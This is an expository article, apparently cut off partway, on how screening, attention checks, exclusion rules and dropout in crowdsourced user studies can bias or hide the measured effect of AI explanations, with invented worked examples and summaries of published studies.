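# How participant screening and exclusion rules shape conclusions in human studies of AI explanations

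## How studies of AI explanations choose and remove participants

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system gave a particular output. An explanation might be a highlighted region of an X-ray, a bar chart of the factors that counted for and against a loan applicant, or a sentence giving reasons. Researchers test whether explanations help by running user studies, in which people do a task with an AI system, some with explanations and some without. The difference in outcome between the two groups is called the explanation effect.

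Experiments that test AI explanations with people are scarce. A literature search for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 18,254 explainable AI papers, of which only 253 contained terms such as "end-user evaluation" or "user interview". Most of the evidence on whether explanations work therefore comes from a small number of experiments, and the results of each describe only the participants who remained at the end. Researchers shape that group through screening rules, which decide who enters or continues before the main data are collected, and exclusion rules, which remove a person's data afterwards. Either kind of rule can change the effect of explanations that a study reports.

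### A loan application and an AI's advice

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is typical enough to serve as a running example. Participants see a web page that lists eleven attributes of a loan applicant and decide whether to accept or reject the application. Most also see an AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy on test cases, which was 83%.

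Cau and Spano divided people into six groups. One saw only the applicant's details and one saw the details plus the AI's advice. The other four saw the advice with an explanation, which took a different form in each group:

- three similar applicants from the training data
- a bar chart of how much each attribute pushed the prediction up or down
- an if-then rule
- three altered versions of the applicant, known as counterfactuals, that show what would have to change for a different answer

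Each participant judged eight practice applications with feedback, then eight that counted, without feedback. The AI was wrong on three of the eight that counted, which is more often than its stated accuracy implies. Cau and Spano chose this error rate to see whether people would follow the AI when it was wrong.

The explanation effect here is the difference between a group that saw an explanation and the group that saw only the AI's advice, because a comparison with the group that had no AI would mix the effects of the explanation and the advice. The bar charts' effect on accuracy did not meet the study's standard for significance. The p-value was 0.035, and Cau and Spano had required 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. A result this close to the threshold could plausibly have changed if a few dozen different people had stayed in the sample.

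### What researchers measure

Task accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. In the loan study, four of the eight applications deserved acceptance, so a participant who accepts everything without reading scores four out of eight, and one who always copies the AI scores five.

Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*, a software framework for running user studies, compute it as a share of all decisions, and compute under-reliance as the share in which the person rejects correct advice. For a yes-or-no decision every error is one or the other, so

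accuracy + overreliance + under-reliance = 1.

In an experiment on credit applications, people who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation scored 0.624, 0.234 and 0.143 on the three measures, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. People who saw no prediction still scored 0.192 on "overreliance", because they sometimes reached the same wrong answer as the model. The raw score therefore overstates how much people relied on the AI, and researchers need a comparison group to interpret it.

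Other studies test understanding. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts what the model will output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, describes this as one of the most prominent tests of objective understanding. Researchers measure self-rated understanding and trust with questionnaires. Ma and colleagues, for example, asked people how much they agreed with "I trust the system's predictions" and "I understand the process by which the prediction was made".

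Explanations often affect these outcomes differently. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to make people feel that they understand a model better, but results for objective understanding are mixed, and only about half of the relevant papers found a gain in trust. Careless answers also affect the outcomes differently. A participant who clicks "agree" on every questionnaire item appears to trust the model and understand it very well, while giving the same answer throughout the loan task pulls accuracy toward one half.

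### Where a study loses people

Researchers exclude some people before anyone sees the study, first by choosing whom to recruit and then by setting filters. Most explanation studies of lay people recruit crowdworkers, who earn money per task on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The platform shows the study only to workers who pass its filters. Cau and Spano admitted adults on Prolific with high English proficiency and an approval rating of at least 95%, meaning that researchers had accepted at least 95% of their past submissions. Ma and colleagues also required 95%, along with US residence and English as a first language. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with a conversational interface, used the same approval threshold and admitted only people on desktop computers.

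Some screening rules follow from the equipment or the task, while others determine which people the results apply to. Studies have repeatedly found that people with a background in AI or computer science respond differently to explanations, according to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023). Rong and colleagues give the example of loan explanations meant for bank customers, which should not be tested on computer science students.

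A qualification task is a stricter form of screening. Workers complete a short exercise, and researchers invite only those who do well to the main study. In the loan example, the exercise might show two invented applicants and ask which of them owes more relative to income.

Participants next give consent and read the instructions, and often take a comprehension check, a question that tests whether they understood them. Ma and colleagues used two true-or-false questions about the purpose of the study and the AI assistance on offer, and disqualified anyone who failed. Someone guessing at random would have a one in four chance of passing. They also write that "no participants were excluded from the analysis", which can be true because the disqualified people left before there was anything to analyse. But a reader who sees only that statement could easily assume that the 371 participants were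 everyone who started.

Comprehension checks can also come after the task. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who had finished the task had to pick the model's stated accuracy from six options, which tested their memory as well as their understanding. Researchers removed 52 of 493 people for failing this check.

Practice trials screen participants only if a study excludes people based on their scores. Cau and Spano told people the right answer after each of their eight practice loans and let everyone continue, whatever their score. If they had required, say, six correct answers, the same trials would have become a screening rule that selects for skill at the task.

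Attention checks are items with an obvious or instructed answer, meant to reveal people who are not reading. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, compared four kinds:

- A blunt item simply tells the reader which answer to give, for instance to select "Slightly disagree" on an agreement scale.
- A trap item buries the instruction. A long paragraph appears to introduce a question about hobbies, and near its end tells the reader to tick only the last option and to write in the box that they read the instructions.
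- A manipulation check asks which version of the study the person saw. In the loan example it could be "Did the AI show you similar applicants?"
- A seriousness check asks people whether researchers should use their data, and promises full payment either way.

Attention checks take many forms. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* had to set two sliders to −20 and 33, and those in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had to judge whether 6 + 19 = 15. Cau and Spano used five obvious checks, spread from the consent form to the start of the main session, and analysed only people who passed all five. Three of the checks came before participants learned which kind of AI assistance they would get, and two came after.

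Studies can also check attention with catch trials, which have a known, easy answer and are mixed in with the real trials. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of machine-generated solutions to a packing problem and asked which was easier to understand. In two of the 25 trials the solutions were identical, and the right response was a separate button labelled "Duplicated solutions". Such a trial is harder to recognise as a check than an instructed item, but a careful participant can still fail it, for example by forgetting that the button exists.

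Studies also lose participants to time rules and dropout. In the loan study, Prolific cut off participants after 60 minutes, while the average completion time was 18 minutes. Other researchers discard responses that were submitted too quickly. Some participants also quit partway through. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* that dropout can differ between conditions when one takes more effort or is less appealing. In the loan study, participants in the counterfactual group had three more applicant profiles to compare in every case than participants in the group without AI.

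The final loss of participants comes at analysis, when researchers apply their exclusion rules, and its size varies a lot. *Explanation Navigator* kept 316 of 320 recruits after two attention-check questions. Pegler and colleagues kept 73 of the 87 people who finished their main study, a loss of 16%. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, the slider check alone removed 66 of 493 people, or 13%, before the memory question removed more. All three samples came from Prolific, so differences in the checks and tasks probably explain at least as much of the variation as differences in the people.

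### Why researchers screen, and how strictly

Studies exclude careless participants mainly to reduce noise. Someone who decides at random behaves the same way with or without an explanation, so each such person pulls the measured difference toward zero, and in online studies no researcher is present to notice. Rong and colleagues call attention or manipulation checks essential for filtering out careless responses, particularly in long surveys and in online surveys of lay users. Attention checks are also common outside AI research. Lundmark and colleagues found that 42% of 139 articles published in 2019 by the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field, used them to exclude respondents.

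Chandler and colleagues argued early on that researchers remove too many participants. They examined 132 social-science papers that had used Mechanical Turk by the end of 2011. In a third of them, researchers reported discarding workers for poor-quality data, on average 15% of the sample (range 3% to 37%). The criteria differed from paper to paper, and researchers often chose them after seeing the data.

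Chandler and colleagues also suspected that some exclusions went unreported. Researchers tend to recruit round numbers of people, and 43% of initial samples were multiples of ten in studies that disclosed exclusions, compared with only 25% in studies that disclosed none. If researchers in the second group had really kept everyone, the two rates should have been similar. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the whole gap.

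Chandler and colleagues' argument was mostly about incentives. Online workers are cheap to recruit and seem endless in supply, so researchers lose little by discarding them. Researchers also have more reason to look for bad participants when an experiment narrowly misses the hoped-for result than when it succeeds. Chandler and colleagues recommended setting the exclusion criteria in advance and applying them before the study begins, through a qualification task. This removes the temptation to pick a rule that favors the desired result. But it leaves open whom the results apply to, and readers are less likely to hear about people screened out before a study than about those removed afterward.

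Another objection is that failing a check is poor evidence that someone was inattentive. The polling company YouGov gave respondents one attention check and randomly varied its position and layout. Placing the check late in the survey raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points, contrary to the company researchers' prediction. Removing a line break between the instruction and the question also raised it. The line break mattered mainly on small screens, where part of the text may have been out of view. Younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on a phone, so excluding respondents who fail a badly laid out check can change the make-up of a sample as well as its size.

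The largest body of evidence on how much strictness affects conclusions comes from Lundmark and colleagues, who analysed 66 survey experiments with 194,433 respondents. Forty percent of respondents failed the checks. The average treatment effect was 0.05 with everyone included and 0.06 among those who passed, and 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant either way, with two gaining significance and two losing it. The people who failed had clearly taken in some of the treatment, since 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction among them alone, although 5 were significant in the wrong direction.

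Manipulation checks separated strong from weak responders best, blunt items were less effective, and trap items did not separate them at all. But a manipulation check asks about the experimental condition, so the condition may affect who passes. Removing people who fail (post-treatment exclusion) can therefore bias the comparison between groups.

These results favour leniency, but they apply only partly to explanation studies. In each survey experiment, about 1,500 respondents passed the check, whereas Ma and colleagues had about 30 people per condition, and the effects they were looking for could be tiny. They calculated that detecting the accuracy differences would take 154 participants in their credit task and 22,395 in a second task, predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend. A check that fails 40% of people would reduce a group of 30 to 18, and the conclusion may then depend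 on which people remain.

### Writing the rules down first

Preregistration is the usual remedy for rules chosen after seeing the results. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses, measures, planned sample size, exclusion rules and analyses, often on a site such as AsPredicted. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. As Rong and colleagues note, a thorough record is evidence against selective reporting and p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one reaches significance. It doesn't show that an exclusion rule is good, because researchers can preregister a badly worded trap item too.

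Researchers sometimes have to revise exclusion rules after preregistering a study. The study with the slider check was preregistered, but some participants reported that the sliders seemed to shift after submission, so the researchers decided to accept answers within two points of the target. This change was reasonable and kept more people in, but it was made after the responses had arrived. Pegler and colleagues avoided some of these late decisions by running an exploratory study first and then a preregistered one that barred everyone who had taken part in the first. Researchers can also preregister an analysis that keeps everyone and report the stricter sample alongside it. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an analysis under other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds.

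### How much published papers disclose

Researchers often do not report how they chose and removed participants, which leaves readers unable to judge those choices. Ramírez and colleagues checked 171 crowdsourcing experiments from major computing conferences, published between 2013 and mid-2020, against a list of details another team would need to assess or repeat the work. The sample covers crowdsourcing in general, not just studies of AI explanations. Each figure below is the share of papers that explicitly described an item, out of those to which it applied.

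| Detail | Papers that describe it |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | 90.1% |
| Criteria for rejecting contributions | 64.1% |
| Target population | 62% |
| Checks during the task | 57.1% |
| Training or practice | 34.1% |
| How returning workers were handled | 27.1% |
| How researchers sampled from the target population | 12.9% |
| Dropouts | 9.9% |

The figures for excluded participants and discarded data were between 21.6% and 31.6%. So researchers were far more likely to state a rule for rejecting work than how many people or responses it removed. Some papers may have given no number because they removed nobody, but the round-number evidence from Chandler and colleagues suggests that this does not explain every case. Ramírez and colleagues saw no clear improvement in newer papers, but longer papers reported more, which suggests that page limits are one cause of the missing information.

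Lack of training is probably another reason. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on heatmap-style explanations, attributes quality concerns about most of those studies to how few XAI researchers have learned to design human experiments. Checklists are an easy partial fix. Ramírez and colleagues made one for crowdsourcing experiments, and Ma and colleagues offer an "evaluation card" that covers preregistration, inclusion criteria, attention checks and exclusions from the analysis. The card does not cover how many people failed the entry checks or quit partway. Without those counts for each condition, a reader cannot tell whether the group with explanations lost more people than the group without.

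## How removing participants changes a measured effect

If exclusions remove different kinds of people from the group that sees explanations than from the group that doesn't, a study can report an effect of explanations that does not exist. Exclusions can also hide a real effect, make one easier to detect, or produce an estimate that is correct but applies to fewer people than readers assume. The worked examples below use invented numbers, but any figure credited to a named study is real.

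### Careless participants dilute an effect

Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points among people who read them, and 30% of participants ignore them. Explanations do nothing for the people who ignore them, so

measured effect = (1 − p) × effect on people who read the explanation,

where p is the share who ignore it. In this invented case the study measures 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 5.6 points takes (8 / 5.6)² ≈ 2.04 times as many participants as detecting 8.

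A share of 30% is plausible. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Dilution weakens an effect but never changes its sign. It mostly makes null results hard to interpret, because a study that finds no effect may have tested a useless explanation or a useful one that few people read. The 5.6-point gain is still accurate for a bank whose loan officers skip the explanations at the same rate, while the 8-point gain measures how well the explanation works when someone reads it.

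Removing exactly the 30% who ignored the explanation would bring the measured effect back to 8 points. Despite the smaller sample, this would be more efficient than keeping everyone, which would take about 43% more recruits for the same chance of detecting the effect. Real checks are less accurate. Suppose a check removes 30% of people, but only half of them would have ignored the explanation. Of every 100 recruits, 70 remain, of whom 55 read the explanation, and the measured effect is 8 × 55/70 ≈ 6.3 points. This effect is larger than it would be with everyone included, but the study needs about 13% more recruits for the same chance of detecting it. In the survey experiments that Lundmark and colleagues analysed, the effect was also slightly larger among people who passed, but not by enough to make up for the lost sample, assuming responses are equally noisy with and without exclusions.

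The calculation assumes that careless people behave the same way in both groups and that researchers are comparing group averages. Otherwise, carelessness can create a spurious result. According to *Careless Responding*, an article in a psychology methods journal, keeping careless participants will often produce false positives or inflated findings, contrary to what most psychologists believe. For example, suppose a questionnaire asks participants whether they agree that they trust a model and that they understand it. Attentive participants mostly disagree with both statements, with no correlation between their two answers, while careless participants tick "agree" for everything. In the pooled data, people who report more understanding also report more trust, and a researcher could conclude that understanding builds trust.

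It is hard to predict in which direction removing participants will change a measured effect. *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020) found signs of careless responding in nearly a quarter of one sample, and the conclusions with and without the respondents who showed them differed in "significant yet unpredictable ways".

A further difficulty is specific to explanation studies. Researchers can time how long people spend on an explanation only in the group that receives one. The comparison group had no explanation to ignore, so researchers cannot identify the matching 30% and remove them too.

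### Exclusion after people have seen the explanation

Take an invented study in which explanations make no difference at all. In each group half the participants are strong and get 80% of decisions right, and half are weak and get 60%, so both groups average 70%. After the task, researchers ask the explanation group a question about the explanations and drop everyone who answers wrongly. Half of the weak participants fail. The people who remain average

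(0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 60) / 0.75 = 73.3%.

The comparison group stays at 70%, and the study reports a gain of 3.3 points from explanations that did nothing. Other patterns of failure give other answers:

| People removed | With explanations | Without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Half the weak, explanation group only | 73.3 | 70 | +3.3 |
| Half the strong, explanation group only | 66.7 | 70 | −3.3 |
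| Half the weak, both groups | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0 |
| Half the weak with explanations, half the strong without | 73.3 | 66.7 | +6.7 |

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the general rule. In simplified notation,

apparent effect = true effect + γ × (u₁ − u₀).

Here u is a characteristic, such as skill, that researchers may never have measured. Among the remaining participants, its average is u₁ with the treatment and u₀ without it, and γ is how strongly u affects the outcome. Random assignment makes u₁ and u₀ equal on average, but removing people for something the treatment influenced can make them differ. In the invented study, let u be 1 for strong participants and 0 for weak ones. Then γ is 20 points, u₁ is 2/3 and u₀ is 1/2, which gives the false 3.3 points. The bias can be any size and in either direction,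 and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Montgomery and colleagues also reversed an effect in real data by removing participants. They showed 1,234 crowdworkers a short biography of a state supreme court judge. A random half saw a version mentioning that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The sample leaned Democratic, and the mention lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. When the researchers kept only people who placed the judge within one point of themselves on a seven-point ideology scale, the mention appeared to raise support by 0.257. Both results were statistically significant.

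This happened because mentioning Trump made people rate the judge as more conservative, moving her average from 3.8 to 4.8. The people who felt close to her after reading about Trump were therefore more conservative than those who felt close to her without the mention, so the comparison was between conservatives and centrists. A study of AI explanations would run the same risk if it analysed only participants who said they understood the model, because explanations are meant to change whether participants say this.

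Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% removed people or adjusted the analysis using something the treatment could have affected. About a quarter removed people or analysed subsets on that basis.

Dropping people who fail a check can create a false effect even when similar numbers fail in each group. In the last row of the table, both groups lose 25% of their members, and the false effect is the largest of all. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove the point in general and give a real example. They repeated a survey experiment on attitudes to nuclear weapons with about 2,700 crowdworkers, and in two of the conditions 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed a question about the article they had read. After they weighted the data to match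 the original sample, women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first condition and 63.7% in the second.

In the same replication, excluding people weakened the main finding. The articles described a planned strike on a weapons laboratory. Nuclear weapons had a 90% chance of success, and the chance for conventional weapons varied between articles. The check asked how large the difference was. Some people who read that conventional weapons had a 70% chance called the difference large. The original study's rule would have excluded them because the researchers' answer was "moderately" more effective, but they had read the article and judged 20 points to be a lot. With them included, approval of a nuclear strike was about as high when conventional weapons had a 70% chance as when they had 45%, which strengthened the original argument that no strong taboo holds the public back.

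The opposite happened in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022). Participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity and then had to say which it was. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping those who failed left more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the prosperity group, which supported a hypothesis that was probably false. A question such as "Which attribute mattered most to the AI?" could cause the same problem in a loan study, because people who already believe that income matters most will pass more often when the explanation points to income.

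Explanations can also affect who is excluded for speed, though less obviously. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. They removed anyone whose median time per review was under two seconds, and anyone who gave all 50 reviews the same label. In some groups, the AI's explanation highlighted the most telling words in the review. Participants who read only the highlights finish sooner, so the two-second rule can remove people who would have stayed in the sample had they seen the plain text. The final groups had between 93 and 101 members, which suggests that the exclusions removed similar numbers of people from each group, though not necessarily the same kinds of people.

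### Dropout that differs between groups

Dropout can bias a comparison in the same way as exclusion, even when researchers remove no one. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions.

*Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, by Collins, describes an experiment that asked people to write about either eyeliner or aftershave. Many left when they saw the task. Of those who stayed, 43% were women in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group, and the eyeliner group weighed about 23 pounds less on average. A second experiment by the same researchers gave a more plausible result. They asked 198 people for their position on gun control and told half of them to write an explanation of it. Afterwards, the writing group appeared to favour gun restrictions more. But 36% of that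 group had quit, mostly opponents of gun control, while nobody had quit the group with no writing to do.

Explanation studies are vulnerable to uneven dropout between groups because reading explanations takes effort. If impatient participants quit the loan study's counterfactual group, the people who remain are more careful than the comparison group, and counterfactuals look better than they are. Counterfactuals can also look worse than they are if conscientious people leave because the task takes too long to do properly, while those who never meant to read anything stay for the payment.

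*Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a replication of a consumer study. One group wrote about three times when resources were scarce, and the other about three things they had done last week. Both then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from price alone. As in the original study, the scarcity group relied less on price, though the effect was much smaller. But many more people had dropped out of the scarcity group, and 23.4% of those who remained had written nonsense or ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Joe and Leif think these imbalances may help explain the effect.

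If bad responders score D points lower than good ones, the gap between their shares in the two groups is enough to produce a difference of (0.234 − 0.111) × D, or about an eighth of D. D was large in this study because there is only one sensible way to judge a monitor by its price. The scarcity effect was absent among good responders, but Joe and Leif point out that this comparison is also flawed, because the task could affect whether someone writes a good answer. The original researchers replied that the share of poor responses in their own data had not differed significantly between groups.

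Efforts to prevent dropout work only partly. In another experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people at the start how much quitting harms a study and having them copy out a promise to answer open-ended questions. Joe and Leif tested a harsher method with 2,101 people. Before assigning anyone to a writing task, they made half of the participants count vowels and warned them that more work was coming. Dropout fell sharply, but the scarcity group still lost many more people than the other group, and Joe and Leif called the results inconclusive.

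### Excluding the people who rely on the AI too much

Participants who accept every AI suggestion within a second or two look careless, but they are also clear cases of overreliance. Many explanation studies test whether explanations reduce overreliance, so a rule that excludes these participants removes some of the behavior those studies are meant to measure.

For this example overreliance means the share of an AI's wrong suggestions that people accept, as in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). (Ma and colleagues divide by all decisions instead.) Let q be the share of participants who accept everything and r the share of wrong suggestions that everyone else accepts. Then

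overreliance = q + (1 − q) × r.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that explanations cut the share of participants who accept all advice (q) from 20% to 10% by prompting some people to think. The remaining participants accept wrong advice 40% of the time (r) with or without explanations. Overreliance then falls from 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%. If the researchers drop everyone who accepted all the advice, they find 40% in both groups and conclude that explanations have no effect on overreliance.

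Exclusion can even make a helpful explanation appear harmful. Suppose the 10% of people who stopped accepting everything still accept 70% of wrong suggestions. Overreliance with explanations is then 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 49%, 3 points lower than in the comparison group. After excluding participants who accept everything, the explanation group consists of this 10% and the 80% who accept 40% of wrong suggestions. Together they accept 39/90 = 43.3%, against 40% in the comparison group.

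Exclusion can also hide harm. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right, and did not improve accuracy. With beer reviews, accuracy was 88% when the AI explained its top answer and 89% when it only stated its confidence. If explanations led some participants to copy the AI so fast that the two-second rule removed them, the true rise in acceptance was larger than the reported one. The study's other rule, which excluded participants who gave every review the same label, is less likely to hide this effect, because participants who copy the AI change their labels as its recommendations change.

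Some studies still use rules of both types. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tests how people respond to advice from several AIs, excluded participants who failed three attention checks and were also among the fastest 5%. It also excluded anyone who answered mechanically, for example by choosing the same option across many items. Requiring failed checks as well as speed makes the first rule less likely to remove people who answer quickly but genuinely follow the advice. The rule on mechanical answers is harder to assess without knowing which items it covers. We can infer little about reliance from someone repeating one option throughout a questionnaire, but the same pattern in their decisions might be informative.

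The problem is older than AI explanations, and security researchers have argued about it. In *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) asked whether standard screening removes the very people phishing research is about. They recruited 300 workers from Mechanical Turk and 300 from Prolific, who answered questions about security and then sorted 14 emails, half of them phishing. They classified participants as dishonest if they finished the whole survey in under three minutes or gave an invalid answer to an open question, and as careless if they passed both of those tests but failed a trap item.

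| Group | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 41% | 4% |
| Honest, failed the trap item | 11% | 41% |
| Honest, passed everything | 48% | 55% |

On Mechanical Turk, honest participants who failed the trap item differed significantly from those who passed in how well they recognised both phishing and legitimate emails. On Prolific, the two groups differed significantly only on legitimate emails. Matsuura and colleagues argue that trap items remove likely phishing victims, and that excluding them may hide what makes people fall for an attack.

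The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. On Prolific, where the trap item would have removed 41% of the sample, detection of phishing emails did not differ significantly between the two honest groups (p = 0.257). The study also had no treatment, so it shows that screening changes how well a sample performs, but not whether it would change the measured effect of a treatment such as a warning message. Attention also varies from hour to hour, so someone who misses a hidden instruction once may be attentive later.

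The distinction between the two types of participant is still useful. Matsuura and colleagues did want to remove some participants. Many of the dishonest Mechanical Turk workers had answered "yes, this is phishing" to every email. The researchers regarded such answers as noise, since they made the workers look very good at catching phishing and very bad at recognising legitimate mail. For a study of AI advice, this suggests removing people who show signs of bad faith unrelated to the advice, such as pasting text into an open question, and keeping those who merely follow the AI without much thought.

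Researchers can also use pay to discourage copying without excluding anyone. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct label and added a bonus for accuracy above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn the bonus by copying it. Because copying meant giving up the chance at a bonus, it is easier to interpret as real overreliance than copying that costs participants nothing.

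### Tests that select for ability

A test before the study leaves the comparison between groups intact, because researchers assign people at random after they pass. But it changes whom the effect describes. If a share π of people would pass, then

effect among everyone = π × effect among those who pass + (1 − π) × effect among those who fail,

and the study measures only the effect among those who pass.

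Excluding people who fail a screening test can make explanations look better or worse, depending on who benefits from them. Suppose half of people pass. If explanations add 2 points for those who pass, because they could mostly do the task already, and 10 points for those who fail, the study reports 2 when the average over everyone is 6. Now suppose that only those who pass can understand the explanations and gain 8 points, while the others misread them and lose 2. The study then reports 8 when the average over everyone is 3. Both cases are plausible, and researchers cannot tell which one they have if people who fail the test never continue to the main task.

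Screening tests vary a lot in difficulty. For a task that involved judging reviews, Bansal and colleagues required people to label four out of six correctly, which someone guessing at random manages about a third of the time. For logic questions from the US law school admission test, they required two correct answers out of two, with four options each, so a guesser had a 1 in 16 chance of passing. They chose the stricter requirement because cheating had been a bigger problem with this task in their pilots. Only 35% of the 508 workers passed and completed the main task. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence, but that finding applies to roughly the best third of the workers who tried, not to crowdworkers in general.

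A screening task can select for diligence instead of skill. Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, asked people to hold a bank card or similar object against the screen and resize a picture until it matched. The task took nine seconds on average. People who did it carelessly also tended to produce erratic data in the main target-clicking experiment, and excluding them made standard models of pointing speed fit better. The researchers say they want to set a minimum standard, not pick top performers. They acknowledge that even this simple task could screen out people with motor or visual impairments who may be trying just as hard. A better fit is useful for estimating the parameters of a known law, but it doesn't make the results more representative. In an explanation study, the erratic participants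 may be some of the people who most need help.

### Earlier checks, complete samples and bounds

The simplest remedy for post-treatment exclusion is to move the checks earlier. Montgomery and colleagues advise placing every attention check before random assignment, even those unrelated to the treatment, because a demanding condition can tire people and make them fail any kind of question. In practice, the checks need only come before participants encounter anything that differs between groups. Two of Cau and Spano's five checks came after that point.

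Early checks have drawbacks. Blackwell et al. note that questions asked before a treatment can change how people interpret it, and cite evidence that some of these effects last for weeks. Matsuura and colleagues suspected that their own checks had made participants wary. An early check also does nothing about people who quit later, and it can still exclude the people who show the behaviour under study. In the first overreliance example, suppose a check before assignment removes the 20% of people who would accept everything when given no explanation. Both groups then show 40% overreliance. This result is unbiased for attentive people, but it misses the 6-point improvement, which came entirely from the people the check removed.

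An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to see explanations with everyone assigned not to, whether or not they read anything or passed any check. In the invented examples, it gives the right answers of 70% against 70% for accuracy and 52% against 46% for overreliance. With diluted effects, it gives 5.6 points, which is the effect of offering an explanation. But researchers have to let people who fail a check finish the study, and pay them. The analysis also can't recover the answers of people who quit, or provide any information about people who failed an entry test.

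To estimate the effect of reading an explanation, researchers sometimes divide the intention-to-treat effect by the share of participants who complied, here 5.6 / 0.7 = 8 points. This is valid only if explanations had no effect on everyone else. Aronow and colleagues warn that this is unlikely when compliance means passing a check, and in Lundmark and colleagues' survey experiments, many treatments affected people who had failed. If those who failed the check still gained 4 points, the average effect across all participants would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 points. Dividing by 0.7 would then give 9.7 points, more than the 8 points attentive participants gained.

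When participants quit, researchers can calculate the smallest and largest effects that the missing answers would allow. Suppose everyone in the comparison group finishes and averages 70%, while 20% of the explanation group quits and the rest average 75%. The explanation group's true average is 60% if everyone who quit would have scored zero, and 80% if they would all have scored 100%. The effect is therefore between −10 and +10 percentage points. Persuading even some of the people who quit to finish can narrow this range considerably.

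Aronow and colleagues give tighter bounds for a narrower question, the effect on people who would pass the check in whichever group they landed. For two groups, the method trims each one by

failure rate in the other group / pass rate in this group,

first from the bottom of the scores and then from the top. In the example with the false 3.3-point gain, 25% of the explanation group failed and nobody in the comparison group did, so only the comparison group needs trimming. Without its lowest quarter it averages 73.3%, and without its highest quarter 66.7%. The explanation group averages 73.3%, which puts the effect between 0 and 6.7 points. The true value of zero is inside the range, and a careful reader would no longer take the 3.3 points as evidence of a gain.

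The bounds widen quickly with more than two groups, because the method adds up the failure rates of all the other groups to decide how much of each group to trim. In a six-group design like the loan study, with 10% failing in each group, it would trim 56% of every group. In the nuclear weapons replication, the bounds for all the conditions overlapped, even though two conditions had failure rates below 8%. Aronow and colleagues have more confidence in preventing failures than in correcting for them, and recommend pilot studies to find out whether people understand the materials before the real experiment.

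## Rule-based explanations tested only on people who passed practice questions

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a rule-based explanation slow or hard to use. They ran six experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2018, recruiting 150 people for each, and analysed data from 367 of the 900 people. Nearly all the others had failed practice questions. Every participant received explanations, so the results compare simpler explanations with more complex ones and don't measure the benefit of having an explanation.

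### Meals and medicines for aliens

In three of the experiments, the researchers told participants that a machine learning system had worked out what individual aliens like to eat in different circumstances. In the other three, the system prescribed medicines for the aliens' symptoms. Nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the explanation, which was a list of if-then rules known as a decision set. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine would learn. This is one of their examples, with brackets added:

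- Rule 1: calm or (nodding and sunny) → spices or (vegetables and grains)
- Rule 2: (rainy and grumpy) or calm → dairy or vegetables

Take a grumpy alien that is nodding on a sunny day. Rule 1 applies because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. Rule 2 doesn't, because it isn't raining and the alien isn't calm. The alien will therefore accept a spice, or a vegetable together with a grain. Participants answered three kinds of question about cases like this:

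- Simulation: what should the alien eat? Ticking "spices" is correct, and so is ticking both "vegetables" and "grains".
- Verification: would spinach and rice satisfy the alien? Yes, because they are a vegetable and a grain.
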